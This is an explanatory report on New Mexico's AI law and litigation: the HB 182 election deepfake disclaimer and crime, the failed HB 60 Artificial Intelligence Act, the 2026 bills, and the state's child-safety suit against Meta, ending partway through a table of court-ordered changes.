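# New Mexico and AI: the election deepfake law, the Artificial Intelligence Act, the Meta and Snap suits, and the national labs

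## Which election ads need an AI disclaimer in New Mexico

New Mexico has passed a law on artificial intelligence (AI) in election advertising and sued Meta and Snap. A bill on automated decisions about people failed. Two nuclear weapons laboratories in the state also work on AI.

The part-time legislature meets for 60 days in odd-numbered years and 30 days in even-numbered years, and the governor largely sets the agenda for the short sessions. The attorney general works all year and can enforce the state's consumer protection law, the Unfair Practices Act, against technology companies without waiting for a new statute. Los Alamos and Sandia are federal laboratories, and the state does not direct their use of AI.

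The legislature passed the election law, House Bill 182 (HB 182), in its 30-day session of 2024. The bill amended the Campaign Reporting Act, which governs campaign money and advertising. It sets a label rule that applies all year and creates a crime that applies only near an election. The two have different tests, and a campaign has to check both.

### What the label rule covers

*New Mexico HB 182 (Campaign Reporting Act)* (2024), the enacted text as reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines an advertisement as a communication to the public, paid or unpaid, that refers to a candidate or a ballot question. Billboards, mailers, recorded phone calls and unpaid social media posts all count. The definition leaves out news stories and editorials, messages from an organization or company to its own members, stockholders or managers, candidate debates, nonpartisan voter guides from charities,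 and statements in court.

In the Act, "candidate" applies only to certain elections. The Act covers primary, general and statewide special elections, county races, and votes on whether to retain a judge, so an ad about the governor's race may need a disclaimer. It does not cover federal, municipal, school board or special district elections, so an ad about a US Senate race or the Albuquerque mayor's race does not need one.

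An ad needs the AI label if it contains "materially deceptive media", meaning an image, video or audio that meets three conditions:

- it depicts an identifiable person doing or saying something that the person did not do or say;
- it reached the public without that person's consent;
- someone used AI to produce all or part of it.

The person depicted does not have to be the candidate, and the depiction does not have to be believable. A clip of the governor riding a dinosaur meets the definition, and so does a convincing fake of her taking a bribe.

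The AI disclaimer requirement has no spending minimum, but other dollar thresholds in the Act cause the most confusion. An older rule in the same section requires a person who spends more than $1,000 on ads in an election cycle to name whoever authorized and paid for them. Elsewhere in the Act, someone who has not yet filed becomes a candidate by raising or spending more than $1,000 for a local or district office, or more than $3,000 for a statewide one. A $5,000 threshold determines which groups must register as political committees.

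### What the label must say, and who can leave it off

The required wording is "This ____ has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", with "image", "video" or "audio" in the blank, whichever apply. It must appear in every language used in the ad. The text must be easy to read on an image and stay on screen throughout a video. In an audio ad, a voice must read it at the beginning and the end, and at least every two minutes if the recording is longer than that. Mixed media need a label in the proper form for each medium. The statute is unclear on whether a video with a faked voice needs a spoken notice as well as a written one, so including both is safer.

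Broadcasters and streaming services may show an unlabeled fake in a genuine news program if they make clear that AI generated it and that it is not accurate. Stations and online platforms are not liable for paid ads if they have a disclaimer policy that matches the law and gave it to the buyer. The exception for satire and parody exempts nothing, because it protects a satirical ad only if the ad carries the same label as other ads.

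The State Ethics Commission enforces the label rule through civil suits. The Babylon Bee's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the main court case against HB 182, puts the maximum penalty at $1,000 for each violation and $20,000 in total. The commission does not have to show that the advertiser meant to deceive anyone.

### When distribution becomes a crime

The criminal section requires much more. Under New Mexico Statutes' *Prohibited use of materially deceptive media* (2024), a person violates it by distributing such media, or agreeing with someone else to distribute it, when all the conditions in the right-hand column are met.

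| | Label rule | Distribution crime |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Anyone who creates, produces or buys the ad | Anyone who distributes the media or agrees to |
| When | All year | Within 90 days before an election |
| Knowledge | Not required | Knows that the media falsely represents the person |
| Intent | Not required | Means to change votes by making voters believe the fake |
| Likely effect | Not required | Reasonably likely to change votes in that way |
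| Penalty | Up to $1,000 per violation, $20,000 in total | Misdemeanor; fourth degree felony on a second conviction |

Including the label is a complete defense to the crime. A conviction also requires that the person acted "willfully and knowingly". Recording Law's *New Mexico*, a guide on a legal information site, lists maximum penalties of 364 days in jail and a $1,000 fine for the misdemeanor, and 18 months in prison and a $5,000 fine for the felony.

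The exceptions for news programs, paid broadcasts and platforms apply to the disclaimer requirement but not to the crime. A station that airs an unlabeled fake in a news report would have to rely on its lack of intent to mislead, which should be enough.

The attorney general and district attorneys can enforce the criminal section. So can the person depicted, a candidate whom the deceptive media has injured or is likely to injure, and any organization that represents voters likely to be misled. These private parties may ask a court for an injunction, but *Opinion No. 2025-09*, by Attorney General Raúl Torrez (2025), concludes that only public prosecutors may bring criminal charges.

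### One ad, step by step

Suppose an invented group, Mesa Neighbors, pays $600 to run a 30-second video on Facebook starting October 10, 2026. The video shows Elena Ruiz, a candidate for the state House of Representatives, telling a room of oil executives that she will close rural schools. She never said this, and the group made the clip with an AI video generator without asking her permission. It also put Spanish captions under the English speech.

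1. The video is an advertisement, since it reaches the public electronically and refers to a candidate in a state race.
2. It is materially deceptive media: Ruiz is identifiable, the speech is false, she did not consent, and AI produced it.
3. The $600 makes no difference to the AI label. It does mean that the group need not name itself as the payer, unless its other ads in the same cycle take the total past $1,000.
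4. The label must stay on screen for all 30 seconds, in English and Spanish. The group would be wise to have a voice read it at both ends too.
5. Without the label, the group faces a civil penalty of up to $1,000. If it hired a freelancer to make the clip, the freelancer who created it and the group that bought it have each committed a violation.
6. October 10 is 24 days before the general election on November 3, so the crime is also in play. The group knew that the clip was false. A prosecutor would still have to prove that it meant voters to believe the clip and that the clip was reasonably likely to change votes.

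If Ruiz were instead running for the US House of Representatives, the same ad would need no label, because a federal candidate is not a "candidate" under the Act. The criminal section should not apply either, because the definition of "election" excludes federal races. HB 182 also does not cover deepfakes unrelated to elections. Torrez proposed separate legislation for those in January 2026, as Daily Lobo's *NM AG announces legislation to protect victims of AI deepfakes* (2026) reported.

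### How the committee rewrote the bill

New Mexico Legislature's *House Bill 182* (2024), in the version that Representatives Gail Chasey and Charlotte Little and Senator Katy Duhigg introduced, would have required a disclaimer on any political ad that AI had generated in whole or in part. Even a candidate who used an image generator only to put a sunset behind her own name would have needed one. The House Judiciary Committee replaced that text with New Mexico Legislature's *House Judiciary Committee Substitute for House Bill 182* (2024), which required the disclaimer only on ads that contain materially deceptive media. The Washington Times (2026) still described the law as a disclosure rule for ads that AI generates in whole or part.

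The committee substitute also widened the bill by changing two provisions that would have kept obvious jokes out of the law, and both changes have caused trouble since. The introduced version counted media as deceptive only if a reasonable viewer or listener would wrongly believe it. The committee replaced that test with lack of consent. The introduced version also exempted satire and parody from the label rule outright, but the committee made that exemption depend on the label.

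The House passed the bill 38–28. The committee's version had an emergency clause, which would have put the act into force immediately but required a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The enacted version has no emergency clause. Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham signed the bill on March 5, 2024, and it took effect on May 15.

### Whether the law is constitutional

Before Governor Lujan Grisham signed the bill, the Public Regulation Commission and the Corrections Department both raised concerns in their analyses about the First Amendment, which protects political speech above almost any other kind. Lujan Grisham wrote in her signing statement that parts of the law were ambiguous and might pose legal problems, and that the State Ethics Commission had concerns about enforcing it. She asked Torrez for a formal opinion that March, and he delivered it on July 3, 2025, after the 2024 election.

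Torrez defended most of the law. Critics had argued that its definition of AI was vague and might cover Snapchat filters or Photoshop. He replied that an ordinary reader would understand it to mean tools that make realistic deepfakes, and that nobody had described enough improper applications to justify striking down the whole statute. Others objected that a law against deception should not exempt fakes made with the subject's consent. He answered that the legislature may address only part of a problem, and that a depiction is less likely to misrepresent someone who approved it.

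Torrez's main argument concerns how strictly a court would review the law. When a government bans political speech, judges apply strict scrutiny, which requires the ban to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a milder test, exacting scrutiny, to disclaimer rules. Under that test, a rule must bear a substantial relation to a sufficiently important interest, and later cases add that it must be narrowly tailored. Torrez argued that the milder test applies to HB 182 because the law lets anyone publish a deepfake as long as it carries a label. He considered the label short, factual and useful to voters, who often cannot detect a fake themselves.

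He objected, however, to requiring a label on satire and parody. He reasoned that they by their nature do not mislead a reasonable viewer, so labeling them does nothing to prevent deception, and he concluded that this part of the statute is "likely unconstitutional on its face".

The argument that satire needs no label because nobody believes it is sound, but it seems to apply equally to other images that nobody would believe. The label rule has no test of whether a depiction would fool anyone, so it also covers fantastical images that are neither satire nor parody, such as an image of a dinosaur.

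Rulings from other states have supported Torrez's view of satire but weakened his defense of the rest of the law. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge temporarily blocked California's election deepfake law. Torrez argued that the case was different because California banned deceptive media, while New Mexico only requires a label. The judge also found California's disclaimer requirement for satire likely unconstitutional, and Torrez relied on that finding for his own view of satire. The court entered final judgment against the California law in 2025. Torrez also cited a Minnesota case, *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), but only for a remark about how hard deepfakes are to detect, and his First Amendment analysis does not rely on it.

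Two later decisions were not available to him. In January 2026 a federal judge in Hawaii permanently blocked a law that made it a crime to distribute materially deceptive election media. She called it "presumptively invalid" because it discriminated by content, according to Sharyl Attkisson's *Babylon Bee wins federal case against law criminalizing political satire* (2026). Hawaii's law can still be distinguished from New Mexico's because it was a ban. That is harder to do with Montana's law, which targeted *undisclosed* AI in political ads, close to what New Mexico's does. A federal judge blocked Montana's law on First Amendment grounds in September 2026, according to Charles's *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes* (2026). Neither decision binds a court in New Mexico, and *Citizens United* still favors disclaimers. But the distinction between a ban and a label,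 on which most of the opinion depends, looks less secure than it did in July 2025.

### The Babylon Bee's lawsuit

The best-documented dispute over a particular item involves a mock travel advertisement for New Mexico, which the Babylon Bee, a satirical site based in Florida, posted on August 4, 2026. It included an AI-generated clip of David Thomson, a justice of the state supreme court, ruling against the First and Second Amendments and "any other amendment that lets people do things". Thomson faced a retention vote in November, which made him a candidate under the Act. The video had no label. A week after posting it, the company sued the members of the State Ethics Commission in federal court.

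The Babylon Bee argues that the label compels it to speak the state's words and "spoils the joke as it begins". It also objects that the law favors news organizations over satirists, since a news story may contain the same fake without a label. It says nobody can know in advance what size of text is "easily readable". It also gives the kind of example that Torrez had found missing, arguing that the phrase "in whole or in part" does not make clear whether AI must have produced the false depiction itself, or whether using AI to draw a border around an ordinary edited photograph would be enough.

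The commission called the suit baseless and said it had never enforced the label rule against political satire, The Washington Times reported. That answer may matter more than the merits, because a federal court can hear a challenge before enforcement only if the plaintiff faces a credible threat of enforcement. The commission has asked the judge to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction. The company points out that the attorney general's opinion does not bind the commissioners and that they have not promised not to enforce the rule against satire.

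Jeremy Farris, the commission's executive director, briefed legislators on the litigation on October 5 in *Updates on significant disclosure and nondisclosure cases* (2026). The motion to dismiss and the company's request for a preliminary injunction were then both pending before Judge David Urias. The briefing covered several enforcement cases that the commission had brought under other disclosure laws, but the only case it listed under the AI provisions was the suit against the commission. The briefing is weaker evidence about criminal charges, because the attorney general or a district attorney would bring those.

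HB 182 could survive a win for the Babylon Bee. The company does not directly challenge the distribution crime, and its video appeared 91 days before the election, one day before the 90-day period began. But it does challenge the definition of materially deceptive media, which the crime depends on. If the ruling is confined to satire, Mesa Neighbors would still have to add a label. If the judge strikes down the definition, the legislature will have to write a new one, and the reasonable-viewer test that the committee removed in 2024 would be an obvious place to start.

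## What the proposed Artificial Intelligence Act would have required

New Mexico's most ambitious AI bill concerned decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Representative Christine Chandler, a Democrat from Los Alamos, proposed it for the 2025 session as House Bill 60 (HB 60). It did not become law.

Chandler and several other legislators introduced the bill as the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (New Mexico Legislature, 2025). In February the House Judiciary Committee, which she chaired, replaced that text with the *House Judiciary Committee Substitute for House Bill 60* (New Mexico Legislature, 2025). The committee's version is later, so it is the better guide to what the bill would have required of companies.

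Piñon Court, a hypothetical landlord in Las Cruces, has 300 apartments and 12 employees. It buys a tenant-screening tool from a software company. The tool uses a machine-learning model to score applicants from 0 to 100 based on their credit history, income and court records. Teresa Baca applies for an apartment and scores 52, and the manager turns her down.

### Whether the tool is high-risk

Most of the duties apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. A system is high-risk, however simple or powerful it is, if it makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one. A decision is consequential if it significantly affects whether a New Mexico resident gets a job, housing, health care, insurance, a legal service, a financial or lending service, or enrollment in education, or the cost or terms of getting it.

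Baca's rejection is a decision about housing, and charging her a larger deposit because of her score could be one too. The score is a substantial factor if the manager uses it as even a "partial basis" for the decision, so Piñon Court could not avoid the act by also calling her references.

A program that applied a fixed rule, such as rejecting anyone whose rent would exceed a third of their income, would fall outside the act unless its maker described it as AI. The committee also excluded anti-fraud software, spreadsheets that only organize data the landlord already has, and chatbots that only give consumers information or recommendations. In *Bill Analysis*, prepared for the legislature's education study committee, Bedeaux (2025) wrote that the chatbot exception appeared to exempt products like ChatGPT. That seems too broad, because the exception is for technology that communicates with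 consumers. A manager who pasted Baca's application into ChatGPT and asked whether to accept her would be using it for something else.

### What the software company would have owed

The software company, as the "developer", would have had to use reasonable care to protect residents from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact based on race, age, disability or another protected trait. The word "impact" matters because a model that isn't given an applicant's race can still reject one racial group far more often than another.

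Most of the developer's work would have been documentation for Piñon Court:

- what the tool is for, what it produces, and its known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- where the training data came from, when and where someone collected it, and the share of each age, ethnic, gender and racial group in it;
- how the company tested the tool for accuracy and bias, and whether any independent studies are public;
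- how the landlord should use and monitor it.

If the company had trained the model only on renters in Dallas and Phoenix, Piñon Court would have learned that before relying on it in Las Cruces. The company would also have had to list its high-risk systems on its website, explain how it manages their risks, and update the page within 90 days of a substantial change. It could have withheld trade secrets, but would have had to tell affected consumers that it was withholding them and why.

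### What the landlord would have owed

Piñon Court, the "deployer", would have had the same general duty of reasonable care. It would also have needed a written risk policy naming the people and procedures it uses to find and reduce discrimination. The New Mexico Department of Justice (NMDOJ), led by Attorney General Torrez, would have set the standards for these policies.

Piñon Court would have had to write an impact assessment every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change to the tool. The assessment would have covered the tool's purpose, data, performance and risks of discrimination, and what the landlord had done about those risks. Piñon Court could have reused the developer's documents for parts it had not changed. It would have had to keep the records for at least three years after it last deployed the tool, and to explain on its website which systems it used and what information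 it collected.

Before the decision, Baca would have received a notice that the tool would play a part in it, with a description of what the tool does and the landlord's contact details. After the rejection, she would have received a statement of the main reason, how far the score contributed, and the source and type of data behind it. If the reason was an eviction case that involved another T. Baca, she could have corrected the record and appealed. A person would have had to review the appeal if that was technically feasible. But the bill sets no deadline for the appeal and does not require the landlord to hold the apartment in the meantime.

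### Reports and lawsuits

If Piñon Court discovered that the tool had illegally rejected applicants because of their national origin, it would have to notify NMDOJ as soon as possible and within 90 days. If it also sent the developer a credible report, the developer would have 90 days to warn NMDOJ and every known customer about the tool's risks of discrimination. HB 60 calls this a "risk incident". The developer's duty would begin once the tool was "reasonably likely" to have discriminated, but the landlord would have to act only after discovering that it had. A complaint from Baca would not trigger either duty unless it led one of the companies to discover the problem.

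Under the introduced text, a developer would have to warn all known users itself after a risk incident, and would send its documentation to NMDOJ only on request. The Daily Lobo's *Anti-algorithmic discrimination bill introduced to New Mexico Legislature* (2025) reported that the developer would have to give the state a list of those users, but the text does not require one.

The act would have taken effect on July 1, 2026, and NMDOJ would have had until January 1, 2027 to write the rules. After that, NMDOJ could have enforced the act and residents could have sued. Baca could have asked a court to declare that Piñon Court broke the law, or to order it to give her the explanation and appeal. She could have recovered her attorney fees, but not damages, under this part of the bill. HB 60 would also have made every violation an unfair practice under the Unfair Practices Act, which has civil penalties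 of up to $5,000 for each willful violation and allows private suits for damages. Consumers might have tried to recover damages that way.

### What the committee changed

| | Introduced bill | Committee's version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the developer's report | Developer discovers, or a deployer credibly reports, actual or reasonably likely discrimination | Same |
| Protected groups | A list of traits, plus any other status protected by state or federal law | Adds gender identity; the catch-all covers the New Mexico Civil Rights Act and federal law |
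| Public bodies as deployers | Not mentioned | Included |
| Exemption from impact assessments | Fewer than 50 full-time employees, plus other conditions | Fewer than 50 consumers affected, plus other conditions |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Developers, unless it is obvious | Developers and deployers, even if it is obvious |
| Leniency for violations | Defense with no time limit | 90 days to fix a violation before the rules; limited defense for one year after them; then none |

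The new catch-all may have accidentally narrowed the protected groups, because the committee's text cites a statute other than the Human Rights Act, New Mexico's main law against discrimination in jobs and housing.

With 12 employees, Piñon Court might have been exempt from impact assessments under the introduced bill, as long as it used the tool only as intended and did not train it on its own data. The committee's version would have required the assessments, because a landlord with 300 apartments is likely to screen more than 50 applicants.

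The introduced bill gave a company a defense against NMDOJ if it had found and fixed a violation through testing or user feedback and followed a risk framework NMDOJ had designated. The committee's first-year defense requires a company to meet five conditions. These include fixing the violation within seven days of when it happened, even if nobody noticed it until later, and relying on the developer's documents for the fix. A developer could hardly meet that last condition. The committee's text is also inconsistent about timing, since it gives NMDOJ enforcement power only once the rules exist but describes how NMDOJ could sue before then.

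### How it compares with Colorado's act

*Fiscal Impact Report* (Hilla, 2025), the legislature's cost analysis of the committee's version of HB 60, called the bill "closely aligned" with Colorado's 2024 act, the first comprehensive state law on AI. Both focus on algorithmic discrimination in consequential decisions.

HB 60 went further than Colorado's act in several ways. Colorado's act applies to persons doing business in the state, which Bedeaux took to exclude state agencies, while the committee's version of HB 60 covered public bodies. A public housing authority using Piñon Court's tool would have had the same duties as Piñon Court. HB 60 also gave consumers a right to sue. The Electronic Transactions Association's *ETA Concerns With HB 60* (2025), a letter from the payments industry, pointed out that Colorado's act did not. Colorado treated a bank as compliant if a regulator examined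 it under published guidance or rules on high-risk AI. Under HB 60, the rules also had to be at least roughly as strict as the bill's own and require regular audits for discrimination.

Colorado's legislature has since revisited the act. TSS Colorado's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* reports that a 2025 attempt to postpone the February 1, 2026 start date failed because opponents kept talking until the midnight deadline. A special session that August moved the date to June 30, 2026. The 2024 text is therefore a good guide to what HB 60 borrowed, but not to what Colorado requires now.

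### The arguments over the bill

Chandler told The Daily Lobo that she wanted to reduce the harm from algorithms with bias or wrong information built into them, and that HB 60 was not a "message bill", one introduced only to make a point. Consumer groups argued that discrimination by software is already illegal but hard to prove. Consumer Reports (2025) called the bill a patch for existing civil rights law and described a résumé screener that found playing high school lacrosse and being named Jared to be the best predictors of job performance. Williams (2025), writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), said AI systems had already led to wrongful denials of housing, loans and medical coverage.

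Both groups would have preferred a ban on algorithmic discrimination to a duty of reasonable care. Consumer Reports worried that a company that took reasonable care might seem free to discriminate. HB 60 largely addresses this concern because it leaves all other legal claims intact. Baca could still have sued under fair housing law even if Piñon Court had taken reasonable care under HB 60.

Wilson (2025), for the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), argued that too many tools would count as high-risk and wanted a system to count only if it was the "principal basis" for a decision, as in a Virginia bill. But Piñon Court could escape that test by having the manager glance at Baca's references and then follow the score anyway. Wilson's point about preparatory work was stronger, since a "partial basis" could be quite minor. The introduced bill exempted narrow procedural tasks,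 but the committee removed that exemption.

**Private lawsuits and compliance costs would hurt small businesses.** Richards (2025), in *US Chamber HB 60 1 30 25*, a US Chamber of Commerce letter, said that private suits have a record of abuse. He also objected to a growing patchwork of state laws and said nobody had studied which gaps in New Mexico law the bill would fill. Limiting the new suits to court orders and attorney fees removes some of the incentive to sue, though the link to the Unfair Practices Act weakens that limit. Consumer Reports identified one gap, the difficulty of proving discrimination inside a "black box". Neither side estimated what compliance would cost a business like Piñon Court.

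The Electronic Transactions Association said that fraudsters could use the notices and data summaries to get around detection systems. It also noted that the introduced bill exempted anti-fraud tools unless they influenced a consequential decision. The committee fixed that, and both versions of the bill let companies withhold information that would create a security risk. The association also called human appeals impractical for credit offers, but the bill required human review only where technically feasible.

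**There is no agreed way to measure the discrimination.** In the fiscal report, Sandia National Laboratories said that measures of bias are inconsistent and sometimes conflict. Piñon Court might want its tool to approve the same share of two groups, or to make mistakes equally often for each. If the groups' payment records differ, the tool usually cannot do both. The Higher Education Department added that an investigation might never reveal how a black-box system reached its answer. Supporters could reply that NMDOJ would settle the details in its rules, after consulting experts, companies and civil rights groups. But the duties would have begun up to six months before the rules were due, and until then companies might not have known which measure to use.

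Public agencies could not afford the Act. Hilla called the cost to the state "indeterminate but substantial" from fiscal year 2027. The courts' administrative office had estimated $400,000 for staff under the introduced bill, before the committee explicitly added public bodies. The Department of Information Technology proposed exempting state agencies and overseeing their AI itself. That would have spared agencies the paperwork, but a person denied Medicaid by an algorithm needs an explanation at least as much as a rejected tenant does.

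### How far HB 60 got

HB 60 passed two House committees but never reached a vote of the full House. The Consumer and Public Affairs Committee recommended it on February 3, 2025, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker (*HB 60*). The Judiciary Committee's official report, dated February 24, records an 8–3 vote for the substitute (New Mexico Legislature, 2025).

EPIC (2025) announced the next day that the bill would go next to the House floor, but FastDemocracy lists no floor vote, only "Action Postponed Indefinitely". That entry is dated February 25, but the session ran until March 22, so it probably marks the bill's death at adjournment rather than a decision to kill it that day. In KANW's *New Mexico lawmakers plan push for AI regulation* (2025), Chandler blamed lobbying by "Big Tech". The industry letters confirm organized opposition, but not why House leaders left the bill waiting for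 almost four weeks.

### The 2026 bills

Chandler returned with a smaller bill, the New Mexico Legislature's *House Bill 28* (2026), the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. It called for notice and a chance to appeal in consequential decisions, and for notices while people use AI companion products. Its title omits HB 60's developer documentation, risk policies and impact assessments. Baca would still have learned about the score and been able to contest it.

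*House Bill 141* (2026), by Representative Linda Serrato, dealt with provenance, or where content comes from. It required tools for disclosing AI-made content and "latent" identification, meaning marks in a file that software can detect but people do not see. It also prohibited spreading deceptive synthetic content. BillTrack50 lists civil penalties of $15,000 per violation, with each day counting separately, and an extra year in prison for felonies committed using AI. House Bill 22, by Representative Michelle Paulene Abeyta, covered the distribution of sensitive and deepfake images.

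Neither HB 28 nor HB 141 passed the House. FastDemocracy's *HB 28* and LegiList's *HB 141* both show "Action Postponed Indefinitely", and BillTrack50 marks HB 28 as dead on February 19, 2026. Both bills were also marked "Not Printed" in the first days of the session, probably because the governor had not put them on its agenda. The fate of HB 22 is less clear. LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Bills* still shows it in committee, but the page is probably out of date because it shows HB 28 there too.

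Two other proposals overlapped with these. Senator Heather Berghmans's Senate Bill 68 would have required public bodies to adopt policies on AI and train their employees. BillTrack50 records that the bill was referred to three Senate committees on January 22. LegiPlex's *New Mexico House Bill HB174* describes a Chatbot Safety Act with safety and transparency standards for companion chatbots, which the attorney general would enforce.

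### Federal limits and the 2027 session

A future bill could also run into federal opposition. In May 2025, Torrez opposed an attempt by US House Republicans to restrict state AI laws, according to Route Fifty's *New Mexico AG opposes U.S. House GOP efforts to restrict state laws* (2025). That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and criticized Colorado's act in particular. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but a revived HB 60 would be an obvious target for such a challenge because it resembles Colorado's act.

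Sponsors can have their bills heard without the governor's permission in the longer session that begins in January 2027. Lujan Grisham's term ends on January 1, so any bill that passes will go to a new governor for signature.

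## How New Mexico sued Meta and Snap over child safety

While HB 60 and its successors stalled, Attorney General Torrez was suing technology companies under laws from the 1960s. He sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in December 2023, and Snap, which owns Snapchat, in September 2024. The Meta case has led to $942 million in penalties and payments, along with an order on how Meta's AI chatbots may talk to children.

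### The decoy accounts and the complaint

Investigators in Torrez's office opened Facebook and Instagram accounts for fictional children aged 14 or younger. They reported that the platforms showed these accounts sexual images nobody had searched for, and that adults found the accounts and asked for explicit pictures. Torrez filed the complaint on December 5, 2023. According to the Santa Fe Reporter (2024), its two main charges were that Meta failed to remove child sexual abuse material and that the addictive design of Meta's sites harmed minors.

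Meta moved the case to federal court that month. The case later returned to state court in Santa Fe, which rejected Meta's argument that it lacked jurisdiction over the company.

The decoys mattered less as the case went on. In his August 6 *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the First Judicial District Court relied on Meta's internal documents, expert witnesses, and testimony from New Mexico teachers, doctors and police.

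### Why the suit targeted design

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Meta would have had a strong defense if Torrez had sued it only for carrying a predator's messages. He argued instead that the harm came from Meta's own choices, such as which accounts it recommended to whom and which features it built to keep teenagers scrolling.

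Biedscheid accepted this. He found no binding decision on similar facts, so he relied on cases from elsewhere. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed and so encouraged dangerous driving. In 2025 Nevada's supreme court allowed a claim that TikTok had knowingly built addictive features for young users.

Design and content are hard to separate, because an algorithm that recommends a video is both part of Meta's design and the way Meta publishes someone else's video. Biedscheid faced this problem when he had to decide what to order.

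Section 230 is less likely to block the claim under the Unfair Practices Act, because that claim concerns Meta's own statements to the public about its platforms.

### How the jury reached $375 million

Biedscheid split the trial in two. A jury heard the Unfair Practices Act claims from February 2 to March 24, 2026. Those claims depended on whether Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms.

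To count violations, the jurors had to decide how many New Mexicans under 18 had used a platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the alleged risks, or would have stayed away if it had. They were counting young people, so a teenager who read ten misleading statements would add one violation to the total. They arrived at 75,000 and chose the maximum penalty for each:

75,000 violations × $5,000 = $375,000,000

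Instagram had 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024, so the jury's figure equals about 38% of them. The real share is probably lower, since many more teenagers used the platforms over the years.

### The evidence on AI

The AI in the case was mostly the software that chooses what people see. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, testified that recommendation algorithms select and rank items according to goals their developers set. Meta records how people behave in its apps and uses the data to predict, moment to moment, what each person is most likely to engage with. He said Meta could set other goals. It could ask users more often what they value, give more weight to safety, or measure whether people benefit over months instead of in short experiments.

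The same software also recommends people, and an internal Meta assessment of Instagram from June 2019 reported that "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". In a 2020 chat, an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature accounted for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the rules. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, said that the product connects people with their interests, and that if a man's interest is little girls, it will be good at finding them for him.

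These documents are stronger evidence than the decoy accounts because Meta's own staff produced them before the state began investigating. But Biedscheid cited no comparable figure for other adults, so the 26% does not show how much more often Instagram recommended teenagers to groomers than to anyone else.

The evidence on chatbots was more limited. Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, testified that adults and teenagers could misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualized conversations, and described the dangers for users under 18. The judgment gives no estimate of how many children in New Mexico had such conversations. Biedscheid was still unimpressed by Meta's defense, writing that the company had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get around its age checks and then expressed "exasperated surprise" that they did not use its chatbots as instructed.

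### Whether social media caused the harm

The second trial ran from May 4 to 22 without a jury. The state asked Biedscheid to find that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, and to order Meta to abate it. Earlier New Mexico nuisance cases involved a junkyard, a dance hall and a sewage plant. Biedscheid also relied on a 1940 case about a man practicing medicine without the necessary skill, which shows that a nuisance in New Mexico need not involve land.

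The state had to prove that Meta was a substantial cause of the harm. Zachary Ward, an expert in health and decision science, analyzed a 2023 survey of New Mexico students and adjusted for other influences the survey recorded. He estimated that 21% of children aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media, or about one in ten of all children that age. His estimates for particular problems ranged from 15% for sleep deprivation to 40% for disordered eating among middle schoolers.

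A single survey cannot easily show whether Instagram use or depression came first, since a teenager may turn to Instagram because she is already depressed. Ward also reviewed the medical literature, giving priority to stronger study designs. The psychologist Jean Twenge, another state witness, cited experiments in which people who cut back on social media became less lonely and depressed.

Three of Meta's experts, Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi, said that studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. A fourth, Justin McCrary, criticized Ward's analysis. Biedscheid found McCrary's presentation of the data incomplete. He rejected the other three because he thought their approach too restrictive, and preferred to weigh the studies together with the state's data and what clinicians had seen. He also noted that none of the three regularly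 treats patients. That objection is weak, because judging a statistical study does not require treating patients, and Ward's own expertise is in computation.

Ward's figures cover all social media, and Biedscheid acknowledged that teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Instagram. He relied on school officials to connect the harm to Meta. They said Instagram caused more of their problems than any other platform. Under New Mexico law, a company can be liable for a nuisance even if others contributed to it.

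### The factory and the fund

Meta compared the case to a suit over a polluting factory. It argued that a court may order the owner to stop the emissions and clean up, but may not demolish the factory, obstruct production, or make the owner treat illnesses that the smoke did not cause. Biedscheid used the same comparison against Meta. He treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and ads as its products, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. In his version, the pollution also spreads beyond the factory, since schools, hospitals and police have to deal with it.

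He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund, on top of the jury's penalty:

- $420 million for treatment;
- $90 million for screening and assessment;
- $33 million for awareness and prevention;
- $15 million for referring young people to care and coordinating it;
- $9 million for running and evaluating the program.

The state had sought about $3.7 billion. Biedscheid cut its 15-year plan to five years because a longer one would treat harms that do not exist yet. He also excluded the cost of new hospitals or clinics and reduced the total because other companies share the blame. If spending were spread evenly across the 15 years, the shorter period alone would reduce the request to about $1.2 billion, so the other reductions removed more than half of that amount. He did not state what market share he assigned to Meta or show his calculation.

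### What Meta must change

The orders last five years and cover only users in New Mexico.

| Subject | What Meta must do |
|---|---|
| AI chatbots | Prevent romantic or sexualized interactions between under-18s and Meta's chatbots. Prevent adults from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor |
| Time limit | Hold each under-18 user to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined |
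| Age checks | Ask for proof of age from accounts that its systems predict belong to under-13s, and mark them for deletion if none arrives within 30 days. Try to build a dedicated under-13 prediction model within two years |
| Contact with adults | Never recommend a minor's account to an unconnected adult. Block messages to minors from such adults |
| Notifications | Stop them for under-18s from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days, with exceptions for messages from connections and urgent alerts |
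| Like counts | Hide them from under-18s unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Warnings | Show a banner linking to safety information, weekly to under-18s and monthly to adults. Show new under-18 users a safety screen every day for 30 days |
| Exploitation reports | Have a person review each report within 48 hours. Disable all accounts of an adult after one offense |

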